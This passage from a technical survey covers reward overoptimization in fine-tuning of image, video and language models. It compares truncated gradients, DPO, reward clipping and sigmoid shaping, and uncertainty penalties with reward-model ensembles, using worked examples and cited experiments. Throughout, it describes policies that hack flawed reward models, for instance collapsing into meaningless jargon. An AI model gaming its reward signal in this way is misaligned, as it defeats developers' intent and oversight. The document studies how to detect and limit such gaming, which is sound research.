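A policy gradient uses only the scores of finished samples, so it can reinforce an error only after the generator happens to produce an image that contains it. *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that full backpropagation and policy gradients both give unbiased estimates of the gradient of the expected score. With unlimited samples, they would push the generator in the same direction, errors included. With a realistic number of samples, the policy gradient is much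 noisier and learning is slower. On a predictor of aesthetic ratings, DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion models.

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the policy-gradient methods as less prone to over-optimization but less sample-efficient. If both methods optimize the same proxy reward, part of that advantage may exist only because the slower one has not yet raised the reward as far. A fair comparison would match the proxy reward rather than the number of training steps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward's timing also matters, because the usual methods score only the finished image and not the intermediate ones. They keep the policy gradient but train a critic that estimates a separate reward for each denoising step, and they periodically reset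 the critic's most active neurons. They report a better trade-off between sample efficiency and scores from reward models not used in training.

Avoiding the derivative does not guarantee a good result either. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compares several ways of tuning a text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. On VBench-2.0, which combines 18 measures of video quality and faithfulness to the prompt, the untuned generator scored 52.99, while the best checkpoint of Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, scored 50.64.

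The same paper also tests whether a reward's derivative is concentrated on the flawed parts of a video. Its reward comes from a frozen vision-language model that answers questions about the video. The researchers damaged part of each of 200 clips with blur, noise or a frozen frame, and measured how much of the derivative fell on the damaged part. When the reward depended only on yes-or-no answers, the damaged part received 1.3 times its share by volume. When the reward also depended on written explanations, it received 2.5 times its share. The damage took up about a tenth of the video, so even with explanations, about three quarters of the derivative fell elsewhere.

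### What truncation saves and what it costs

Differentiating through every step takes a lot of memory. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of about one terabyte for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and one image per batch. Clark and colleagues used less memory by storing only the input to each step and recomputing the rest, and by training small added matrices (LoRA weights) instead of the whole network. This let them compare short chains of steps with the full chain.

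Shorter chains generally scored higher on HPSv2, a reward model trained on human choices between images, which was also the training reward. The untuned generator averaged 0.270. Differentiating through all 50 steps raised this to 0.303, through 30 steps to 0.312, through 10 to 0.343, through 5 to 0.350, and through only the last step to 0.347. The likely reason is the product of J terms in the chain rule. If every step enlarges a small change by 10%, the term for the earliest of 50 steps is over 100 times as large as it would be without that growth. Measured gradients did grow sharply with K. Limiting their size improved the full chain's score, but it remained below those of the short chains.

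*Diffusion-DRF* found the opposite trend over a narrower range, using at most 4 of 25 steps.

| Steps differentiated (K) | VBench-2.0 score | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 52.99 | – |
| 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

Repeated runs at K = 4 had a standard deviation of 0.26, so K = 1 hardly differs from no tuning, and the last increase is not much larger than the noise. The image and video results conflict less than they seem to. Both favour a few steps over one, though only slightly for images, and the video experiments did not test the long chains that performed badly for images. The HPSv2 figures also measure the proxy reward itself, while VBench-2.0 was not used in training.

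Omitting terms biases the gradient and can change its direction. For example, a two-step sampler might output a single number, with x₁ = a·x₂ + θ and x₀ = a·x₁ + θ. The derivative of x₀ with respect to θ is 1 + a, but DRaFT-1 computes only 1. If a = 0.5, the truncated derivative is too small but has the right sign. If a = −2, the true derivative is −1, so an update intended to raise the score lowers it. In real networks, Clark and colleagues found that the gradient through one step was nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30.

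Ren and colleagues warn that this bias can ruin training. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic reward with truncated gradients, the reward fell sharply, and fell furthest when the gradient passed through the fewest steps. They report that such a collapse turns images into pure noise. This is not reward hacking, because the proxy reward also falls. Their result conflicts with that of Clark and colleagues, who tuned the same generator on an aesthetic reward and found that learning was faster when the gradient passed through one step than through the full chain. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict. For example, Clark and colleagues limited gradient size in all their experiments, and decayed their LoRA weights to pull the model towards the original.

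Truncation does not always lead to collapse, even in the experiments of Ren and colleagues. Their method differentiates through the last step, then estimates the contribution of the other steps by combining random perturbations with differentiation through a short, randomly placed stretch of the chain. Without these additions, the method reduces to one-step truncation, which still beat the untuned generator on all four reward models used for evaluation. On ImageReward, for instance, the untuned generator scored 32.9, one-step truncation 60.1, and the complete method 76.6. But removing the bias only makes the gradient match the reward model's score more accurately, so the generator also follows the score more closely where it is wrong.

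### Truncation does not confine the damage

Diffusion models settle an image's overall layout in the early sampling steps. A stop-gradient near the end of sampling keeps the reward's derivative from reaching those steps, so one might hope that the reward model would alter fine detail without affecting composition or variety.

Ignoring the earlier steps when computing the gradient does not leave them unchanged, because all steps use the same parameters. In the two-step sampler, DRaFT-1 ignores the earlier step when it computes the derivative. But when an update changes θ by δ, the output moves by (1 + a)·δ, because both steps use the new θ. Clark and colleagues confirmed that this happens in a real generator. They trained LoRA weights through only the last few steps, then switched them on for different portions of sampling. The images changed substantially only when the weights were active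 for at least 10 to 20 steps.

As a result, the images become less diverse. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL on a later version of HPSv2. As the score rose, faces became more alike and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds. The researchers then used the original model for the first 10 of 40 steps and the tuned model for the rest, which raised the average dissimilarity between images for the same prompt from 0.172 to 0.220. For SDXL, a larger generator, it rose from 0.153 to 0.232 when the original model carried out the first 20 steps. Using the original parameters protected the early steps, which ReFL's stop-gradient had not done.

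Sorokin and colleagues also changed the training itself. Their method, ImageReFL, adds noise to real photographs and trains the generator to remove it, so the tuned model learns to improve images late in the denoising process. They use the tuned model for only the last 10 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 on SDXL. In a study with 20 participants, ImageReFL beat ReFL on diversity in 69% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the generator and reward. It also won on attractiveness in three of the four settings, with 69% to 73%, and lost narrowly in the fourth. These results can't be attributed to the late start alone, because the training also included a penalty that kept the model close to ordinary denoising.

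One argument even implies that truncation encourages hacking. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that an image's structure is largely fixed by the late sampling steps, so further optimization amplifies small details to suit the reward. They therefore apply the preference reward only in the middle of sampling, whereas truncated methods compute their gradient in the late steps. But their method is a policy gradient, so their results do not test whether the argument holds for truncated derivatives.

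The choice of reward seems to matter more than the stop-gradient. *Diffusion-DRF* truncated the gradient both for its own reward and for VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human preferences. With VideoAlign, the benchmark score rose at first and then declined, and the best checkpoint's diversity score was 52.4, compared with 58.6 for the untuned generator. With the paper's own reward, diversity rose to 64.4, although training still collapsed after about 3,000 steps. This reward also needs a matching real video for each training prompt. Without those videos, the improvement over the untuned generator was within the noise.

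Disrupting the reward model's derivative also failed to stop the generator from converging on nearly identical images, even when Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of truncation on hacking. To do that, people or an independent judge would have to compare generators trained with different values of K at the same proxy reward. The comparisons across K measured either the proxy reward or general quality. They support truncation as a way to save memory and, for long chains, to avoid exploding gradients, but they give no good reason to expect it to reduce hacking.

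### Why text breaks the path

The policy is a language model that chooses one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The reward model receives each chosen token as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A small change in the policy's parameters changes the token probabilities, but for a given random draw it usually leaves the chosen token the same and only occasionally switches it to another. The derivative of the choice with respect to the parameters is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches.

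The Gumbel-softmax relaxation restores a usable derivative. Let ℓ_i be the logit of token i, its score before conversion to a probability. The program draws a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token and computes g_i = −log(−log u_i). Choosing the token with the largest ℓ_i + g_i is exactly equivalent to sampling from the model. The relaxation replaces this choice with weights,

w_i = exp((ℓ_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ℓ_j + g_j)/τ),

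and gives the reward model the weighted average of the token embeddings. The score now varies smoothly with the logits, and the chain rule works again.

Lowering the temperature τ makes the reward model's input more realistic but the gradient more variable. Suppose there are two tokens and the noisy logit of one exceeds the other's by 1. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the reward model receives a blend of two words, which never occurs in its training data. At τ = 0.1 the larger weight is 0.99995, so the input is almost a real token, but the derivative of that weight drops from 0.20 to 0.0005. In a near tie, the derivative would be 2.5. The gradient is therefore almost zero for most draws and very large for a few. A common compromise is the straight-through estimator, which passes the real token forward and uses the relaxed derivative in the backward pass. This keeps the input realistic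 but biases the gradient.

Another practical obstacle is that the policy and the reward model must share a vocabulary, or something must translate between them. Differentiating through a whole response also means going back through every token. A response may have thousands of tokens, compared with 25 or 50 denoising steps, so the memory and truncation problems would return on a larger scale.

No published work appears to thoroughly compare language-model methods that train through a reward model in this way with PPO or GRPO, or to carefully test them for reward hacking. The evidence from images suggests caution. Relaxation would expose the policy to the reward model's slope between real tokens, where human comparisons constrain it least. *Diffusion-DRF* differentiates through a language model without facing this problem, because that model is the critic and its answer is fixed in advance.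 The derivative runs from the probability of that answer back to the video, and no step samples a token.

### A scoring layer on the policy's own network

Developers can save memory by using the policy network as the body of the reward model. Let h_θ(x,y) be the policy network's activations after it has processed a prompt x and response y. A small scoring layer with weights v computes the reward r = v·h_θ(x,y). This design has several possible paths between the reward and the policy, and a stop-gradient blocks only some of them.

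Fitting the scores to human comparisons normally updates both v and θ, so it changes the policy outside the reinforcement learning steps. Detaching h_θ in the reward loss prevents this because the loss then updates only v. However, the scoring layer can then use only the features that the policy's network already computes. If nothing in h_θ distinguishes a true statement from a merely plausible one, a single layer on top cannot learn the difference.

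Reward-model errors can also reach the policy through its own update if the program differentiates the score directly. The derivative of v·h_θ with respect to θ includes a part that raises the score by changing the network's activations without changing the text. For example, if v and h_θ are single numbers, 2 and 1, raising h_θ to 1.5 lifts the score from 2 to 3 for the same text. Treating the score as a constant during differentiation removes this incentive, and an ordinary policy gradient already does so.

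Even with both stop-gradients, each policy update changes θ, and therefore the scores. If the scores of all responses to a prompt rise by the same amount, the advantages in Dr.GRPO stay the same, because subtracting the group mean removes the shift. But if some scores rise more than others, the ranking of the responses can change without any new human judgement. Preventing this requires scoring with a frozen copy of the network, which loses much of the memory saving. The alternative is to refit the scoring layer as the policy changes.

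Clark and colleagues built a critic that judges half-finished images by using the generator's own network to predict the finished image and then applying an adapted copy of the reward model. They blocked the derivative through that prediction to keep it from interfering with the generator's training. The method did better than full DRaFT but worse than the truncated versions. They did not run it with the derivative left in, so their results do not show how much the block contributed.

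### Direct preference optimization has no link to cut

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the sharing of parameters to its limit. It starts from the optimal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty, π∗ = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, and solves for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, the term with Z(x) cancels. Substituting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

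L = −E[log σ(m)], with m = β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

where y_w is again the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. Minimizing this loss fits a reward model and trains a policy at once, because they are the same network. There is no separate score to bound or discount, and no module to freeze while the other learns. A stop-gradient on the implied reward would remove the whole training signal.

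Gaps in the comparison data also affect DPO. In the three-response example, suppose that every comparison is between A and B, because C is too rare to appear. The loss then depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of A and B. Two of the policies from the first section, both for β = 0.5, have the same ratio, about 11.4, and therefore the same DPO loss. One is the optimum for the true reward, which almost never produces C and earns a true reward of 0.92. The other is the optimum for the flawed reward model, which produces C 46% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.05. Whether training moves toward one or the other depends on the network's starting point and how it generalizes, because the comparisons don't distinguish between them.

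Another weakness is that labels can be more decisive than the preferences behind them. People may prefer A to B 73% of the time, but if the dataset compares the pair only once, it may record only that A was preferred. The loss for that pair, log(1 + exp(−m)), keeps falling as m grows, so a perfect fit gives B a probability of zero. No choice of β prevents this, because β only changes how quickly m grows as the policy moves. In ordinary RLHF the reward model can have the same error, but developers freeze it while its scores are finite, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts toward high-scoring responses.

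*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that over-optimization occurs in practice with DPO and related losses. Quality deteriorated at larger KL divergences much as it does in ordinary RLHF, often before training had completed one pass through the dataset.

The evidence from video generation is weaker. In the *Diffusion-DRF* comparison, the best checkpoint of Flow-DPO, a DPO-type method, scored 50.27 on VBench-2.0, 2.7 points below the untuned generator. Its physics score rose from 48.4 to 54.8, but its score for realistic humans fell from 80.7 to 71.8. These figures come from a single run reported by the developers of a competing method. The comparison also doesn't report the implied reward, so it doesn't establish that reward hacking caused the loss of quality.

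Online DPO, described in the first section, brings back a separate judge to choose between new responses. Developers can therefore filter the judge's choices, or give them less weight, before the policy learns from them.

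## Bounding the reward and limiting how far it is optimized

A developer who distrusts a reward model but does not know which of its scores are wrong can reduce the influence of all of them. The usual methods are to raise the KL penalty, stop training early, cap the reward, or pass it through a function that levels off at high values. None of these requires a new reward model.

### Four ways to weaken every score

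Policy-gradient training applies the KL penalty by replacing the reward model's score with

r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

At β = 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.35 points from the score of a response that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference policy. The response stops gaining on another once the penalty cancels its lead in score. In the running example, C leads A by 2 points, so its odds against A grow by a factor of exp(2/β), which is 55 at β = 0.5 and 3.8 at β = 1.5. The same penalty applies to deserved gains, so with correct scores, raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 would lower the expected true reward from 0.92 to 0.74.

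Developers can estimate part of this trade-off before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal policy's gain in any reward r′ equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between r′ and exp(r/β)/Z(x). In the paper's experiments, fewer than a thousand sampled responses per prompt usually gave a stable estimate of the gain in proxy reward, although small values of β needed more. Estimating the gain in true reward would also require human judgements of those samples, and a response as rare as C might hardly appear among them.

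Early stopping leaves the scores alone and limits the number of updates. Its effect is easiest to see in the simplified setting of Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, if each response has its own adjustable logit and training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward. The logit of response y then grows at the rate

π(y)·(r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. At the start of the example this rate is 0.22 for A and 0.02 for C, because C is so rare. Without any KL penalty, the expected true reward climbs from 0.59 to about 0.97 before C takes over and drives it towards −1. A well-timed stop therefore beats the 0.67 that the best β achieves when training runs to the end. Real training works from samples, and its responses share parameters, so the safe period may be much shorter. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it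 gives no warning of the peak.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, since it stopped the policy earlier on the same curve.

A ceiling c replaces the score with min(r(x,y), c). Responses above the ceiling all get the same advantage, so training no longer favours one over another. A centred sigmoid keeps them in order but shrinks the gaps:

r_shaped(x,y) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)),

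where y_ref is a response sampled from the reference policy. A developer can average this over several such responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the predicted probability that a person prefers y to the reference response. Raising the centred score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

The closed form for the optimal policy gives these results at β = 0.5, with the sigmoid averaged over all reference responses.

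| Score used in training | A | B | C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Ceiling of 2 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Ceiling of 1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.89 |
| Ceiling of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.013 | 0.78 |
| Centred sigmoid | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

A ceiling of 1 cuts C from 46% of outputs to 1.5%. A lower ceiling does worse because it removes part of A's deserved lead over B. The sigmoid also compresses that lead, but a smaller β can compensate, so its true reward at a single β slightly understates how well it can do. At its best β, about 0.22, its true reward is 0.71.

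The two methods differ most when β is very small. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as the sigmoid, leaves C with the highest score, so C eventually dominates the outputs as β shrinks. With the sigmoid, it makes up 91% of outputs at β = 0.05. A ceiling of 1 keeps C's share at or below 1.6%, however small β becomes.

The group of four responses from the first section (A twice, B once and C once) shows how bounding the reward affects a single update. With unchanged scores, each A had an advantage of −0.25 and C had +1.75. A ceiling of 1 changes both to +0.25, so the update again makes A more likely, but it still makes C more likely too. The sigmoid gives each A −0.02 and C +0.30, which makes the update much smaller but leaves both signs wrong.

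### An exploit that scores like a good answer

Clipping works in the example because the reference policy seldom writes C. After clipping, A and C have the same score, so training preserves the ratio of their probabilities. If the reference policy produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C would make up 27% of outputs under a ceiling of 1, and the true reward would be 0.41. If the reward model had already scored C at 1, the ceiling would have no effect.

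Clipping also creates a tie between A and C. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of the two maximizes the clipped reward, although the true reward of these mixtures ranges from −1 to 1. Raising the ceiling from 1 to 1.01 would make C alone optimal. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses such jumps, in which a tiny change to nearly equal rewards switches the optimal policy. Entropy regularization, which rewards randomness, removes the jumps but makes the policy less decisive. The KL penalty has the same stabilizing effect here. At β = 0.5, raising the ceiling to 1.01 changes the odds of C against A by only 2%.

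### Reward shaping in practice

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare these methods most directly in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, using PPO and a reward model that ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. A separate language model judged how often the policy's responses beat the starting model's.

Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. Among sigmoid-like curves, the centred versions consistently gave higher win rates than the uncentred ones. Fu and colleagues explain that the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so its centred scores begin near zero, where the curve is steepest. With a curve shifted to the right, the policy learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward anyway.

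Centring also removes the offset shared by all the scores for a prompt. Comparisons between responses do not determine this offset, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

The researchers then tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, after one pass through the training data. They measured win rates against the starting model, adjusted for length.

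| Score used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

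Training on the unchanged reward ruined the policy. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote a meaningless string of technical and cosmic vocabulary. Clipping did no better, probably because its limits depend on running statistics that change with the policy. In the three-response example, the ceiling would start at 1.17, but if C grew to 46% of outputs, it would rise to 2.92, barely below C's score. Min-max rescaling also uses running statistics, but its range can only widen, so a single extreme score permanently shrinks the differences between ordinary scores. The log of a sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower limit.

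All these runs used a KL weight β of only 0.005, so the table doesn't establish that the centred sigmoid beats an unchanged reward with a well-chosen penalty. With a weight this small, bounding the reward puts no practical limit on the optimal policy. If rewards span a range R, that policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to exp(R/β), which is exp(200) for R = 1. The sigmoid's protection must therefore come from slow learning on the flat part of the curve. Fu and colleagues likewise conclude that the method delays reward hacking. During a second pass through the data, the win rate declined with min-max rescaling but stayed high and fairly stable with the centred sigmoid.

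Slower deterioration makes early stopping easier. The shaped reward levels off while the win rate is still high, so developers can use the plateau as a signal to stop. The researchers acknowledge that shaping does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly reduces how much performance is lost by choosing a poor checkpoint.

They also compared shaped and unchanged rewards on a second dataset with four base models. With PPO, two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, collapsed under the unchanged reward but not under the centred sigmoid. A third, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually with either reward. Shaping helped less with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unchanged reward, and ended near 62% with the shaped one. Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly higher without shaping, at 84% compared with 81%.

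Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between algorithms to PPO's value model, which has trouble learning from extreme rewards. GRPO has no value model. Another possible cause is that GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which reverses much of the sigmoid's shrinking. In the group of four, C's advantage after this division is 1.61 with the unchanged scores and 1.52 with the shaped ones.

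The win rates depend on automated judges. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from runs with the centred sigmoid and put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They did not check unshaped runs this way, though the chip design example suggests people would agree with the judge there too.

### Which errors do the damage

Whether bounding the reward is worth its cost depends on where the errors lie. Let r∗ be the true reward, e = r − r∗ the error, and π_true the optimal policy for r∗. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by optimizing r instead. It simplifies to

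loss = −Cov(r∗, exp(e/β)/E[exp(e/β)]),

with the covariance and the average taken under π_true. Errors do harm when they favour responses with low true reward, and their weight grows exponentially as β shrinks. C's error of 4 multiplies its weight by 55 at β = 1, by about 3,000 at β = 0.5 and by almost 9 million at β = 0.25.

The loss itself cannot grow exponentially forever, because it cannot exceed the range of the true reward. In the example, the loss is 0.16, 0.87 and 1.95 at these three settings, and its maximum is 2. The formula also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In the paper's experiments, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the optimum at every KL divergence tested, while best-of-n sampling came close. The paper lists a further assumption, that errors average out to zero across reward models. Its result about averaging several reward models depends on this assumption,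 but the formula above does not.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine how much errors matter at each level of the reward. They assume that true rewards under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy is a function of the true reward that rearranges these values without changing their distribution. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, and a response with proxy score u has weight exp(u/β). Responses with proxy scores in the top tenth make up 15% of the policy's outputs at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

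A reward model can therefore be wrong about most responses and still work. Suppose it ranks the best tenth of responses correctly and the rest in reverse order. At a KL divergence of 2, the expected true reward is 0.84, compared with 0.95 for a perfect reward model. At 2.9, it is 0.97, compared with 0.98. But errors like the one on response C do more harm. Exchanging a perfect model's scores for the best 1% and worst 1% of responses lowers the expected true reward at 2.9 from 0.98 to 0.59.

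The assumptions are strict. They treat a reward model's score as a function of the true reward, but a real reward model may give different scores to two equally good responses. Still, the experiments in *Chasing the Tail* support the same conclusion. *Chasing the Tail* trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using lists of grading criteria that another language model had written and refined by comparing pairs of answers. On medical prompts, the win rate against a stronger model was 22.4% when the criteria came from comparing two good answers, 26.5% with two excellent ones, and 34.4% with four pairs of varied excellent ones. The same language model wrote the criteria and judged the results, but scores on a separate medical benchmark also rose, from 0.29 to 0.35.

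Clipping and shaping discard distinctions among high-scoring responses. According to this theory, that helps if those distinctions are mostly wrong and hurts if they are right. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts until the prediction passed about 0.8, which supports flattening the reward beyond that point for that model. Flattening would make less sense for criteria that someone had refined specifically to tell excellent answers apart.

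Errors can also be harmless or useful because of how training proceeds. Shang and colleagues sort them by their effect on how fast the true reward rises, using the growth rate given earlier for early stopping. A wrong score below the policy's current average is usually harmless, since the response loses probability anyway. A wrong score for a very rare response is harmless for a while, because its small probability keeps its growth rate low. This gives some protection against C, but the paper's guarantee for rare responses weakens exponentially with training time. If the error is as large as the reward scale allows, keeping the policy within 0.01 of the one trained on correct scores for one unit of time requires an initial probability below about one in two million, whereas C's probability is one in a hundred.

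Some reward-model errors speed up learning. If a mediocre response is much more common at the start than the best one, policy gradient can concentrate on the mediocre response first and stay there for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives that response a low score prevents this delay. The same mechanism explains the safe period before the policy shifts to C. Under the proxy reward, A is the mediocre response, so the policy settles on it first, and in this case it should stay there.

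Rewards that rise fast and then flatten bring mediocre responses closer in reward to the best ones, so this shaping may draw the policy toward mediocre responses first. Shang and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both allowed it to learn both.

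Their proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy. As a practical test, they trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared ordinary accuracy with a version that ignores errors that are harmless under their theory. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The classification therefore explains why accuracy is a poor guide but doesn't provide a good replacement.

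### The cost in learning speed

Flattening the scores brings those of different responses to a prompt closer together, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this slows learning. The time policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores for responses to the same prompt under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. This holds whether the expected reward is measured by the proxy or the true reward. It also holds for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, since such a model can still score all the likely responses almost equally and give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

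In the example, a ceiling of 1 lowers the variance only from 0.29 to 0.24. The centred sigmoid lowers it to 0.014, about 1/21 of its original value, which raises the lower bound on training time by a factor of 2.7. However, much of this effect comes from rescaling the reward. The sigmoid's slope at zero is 1/4, which alone divides the variance by 16, and a higher learning rate with a proportionally smaller β would compensate for the rescaling.

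Razin and colleagues ruled out this simple explanation by putting all rewards on the same scale. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, treating a strong reward model as the true reward. One of the rewards they tested was the true reward, flattened so that it kept every ranking but separated responses less. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on learned reward models that had several times the variance but ordered only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. During the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model did better than the unflattened true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

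The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to the start of training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. High variance also speeds up learning when the reward model is wrong. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward but no comparable gain in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

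Centring removes much of the conflict because it puts the steep part of the curve at the rewards the policy starts with and the flat part at the rewards it reaches later. Fu and colleagues tested a right-shifted curve, which does the reverse. Training with it started slowly, which is consistent with the theorem, but they did not measure the reward variance within prompts, so the result supports the theorem only indirectly.

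With a fixed ceiling, learning slows as the policy improves. Once A and C together make up 92% of outputs, as they do under a ceiling of 1, about 27% of groups of 16 responses contain no other answer, and every advantage in those groups is zero. The policy then learns nothing from comparing A with C, which is desirable only because the reward model ranks them wrongly. If C were an excellent answer that deserved its score of 3, the same ceiling would stop the policy from learning to prefer it. Avoiding this problem requires evidence about which high scores to doubt, which uncertainty penalties are meant to provide.

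## Discounting and correcting unreliable scores

An uncertainty penalty lowers a score only as far as there is reason to doubt it, whereas a ceiling lowers every high score, including those that good responses deserve. To apply the penalty, developers need a range of plausible rewards for each response and a rule for converting that range into a single score for training.

### The pessimistic effective reward

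Hahami and colleagues derive such a rule from robust optimization. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q to make the average reward low, but must pay β·KL(Q‖p) for the change. The response's score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min_Q {E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p)}.

To solve this, let Q∗(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/M, where M = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Substituting Q∗ turns the expression in braces into β·KL(Q‖Q∗) − β·log M. A KL divergence is never negative, so the adversary does best by choosing Q = Q∗, and

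r̃ = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

This pessimistic effective reward has the same form as the optimistic one from joint inference, with two signs reversed, and it is never higher than the mean. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it equals

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

In the running example, the belief about C's reward has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and β = 0.5. The adversary lowers the mean to −5, and the term that discourages large changes adds 4, so C's score becomes −1. A and B have known rewards and keep their scores of 1 and 0. Under the resulting policy, C makes up 0.03% of outputs and the expected true reward is 0.92. Both figures are exactly the same as with correct scores, because the example's numbers were chosen to make the reduction in C's score equal the reward model's error of 4. With a standard deviation of 1, C would score 2 and make up 10% of outputs.

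The penalty also lowers accurate scores. If A's reward had a standard deviation of 1, its score would fall from 1 to 0, the same as B's. The policy would then hardly move from the reference policy, and the expected true reward would be 0.60.

Comparisons cannot determine the common level of the rewards, and penalizing uncertainty about that level can skew the policy toward one response. Suppose again that C's reward is fixed at 3, while the rewards of A and B move together with a standard deviation of 2. The penalty lowers A to −3 and B to −4 but leaves C at 3, so C makes up 99.96% of outputs. Developers can avoid this by penalizing uncertainty about the difference between a response's reward and that of a reference response, because comparisons provide information about differences.

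### Ensembles

Developers penalized uncertain scores before this derivation existed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization, or UWO). According to Ono and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in the gold-model setting.

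Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules follow from the pessimistic effective reward. When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so the formula reduces to the mean. As β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average of the exponentials, so the formula gives the worst case. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is exact when the scores are normally distributed. For three reward models that score a response at 1, 3 and 5, the formulas give these values.

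| β | Pessimistic effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −10.33 |

The two agree when β is large. At β = 0.5, the variance rule already gives a lower score than any model in the ensemble.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. But so few models also give a poor estimate of the variance. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical error is 71%, which for response C would mean a penalty of 4 ± 2.8. The value λ = 1/(2β) is also questionable, because it assumes that one β should set both how far the policy may move and how much the developer distrusts the reward model. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these could be separate settings.

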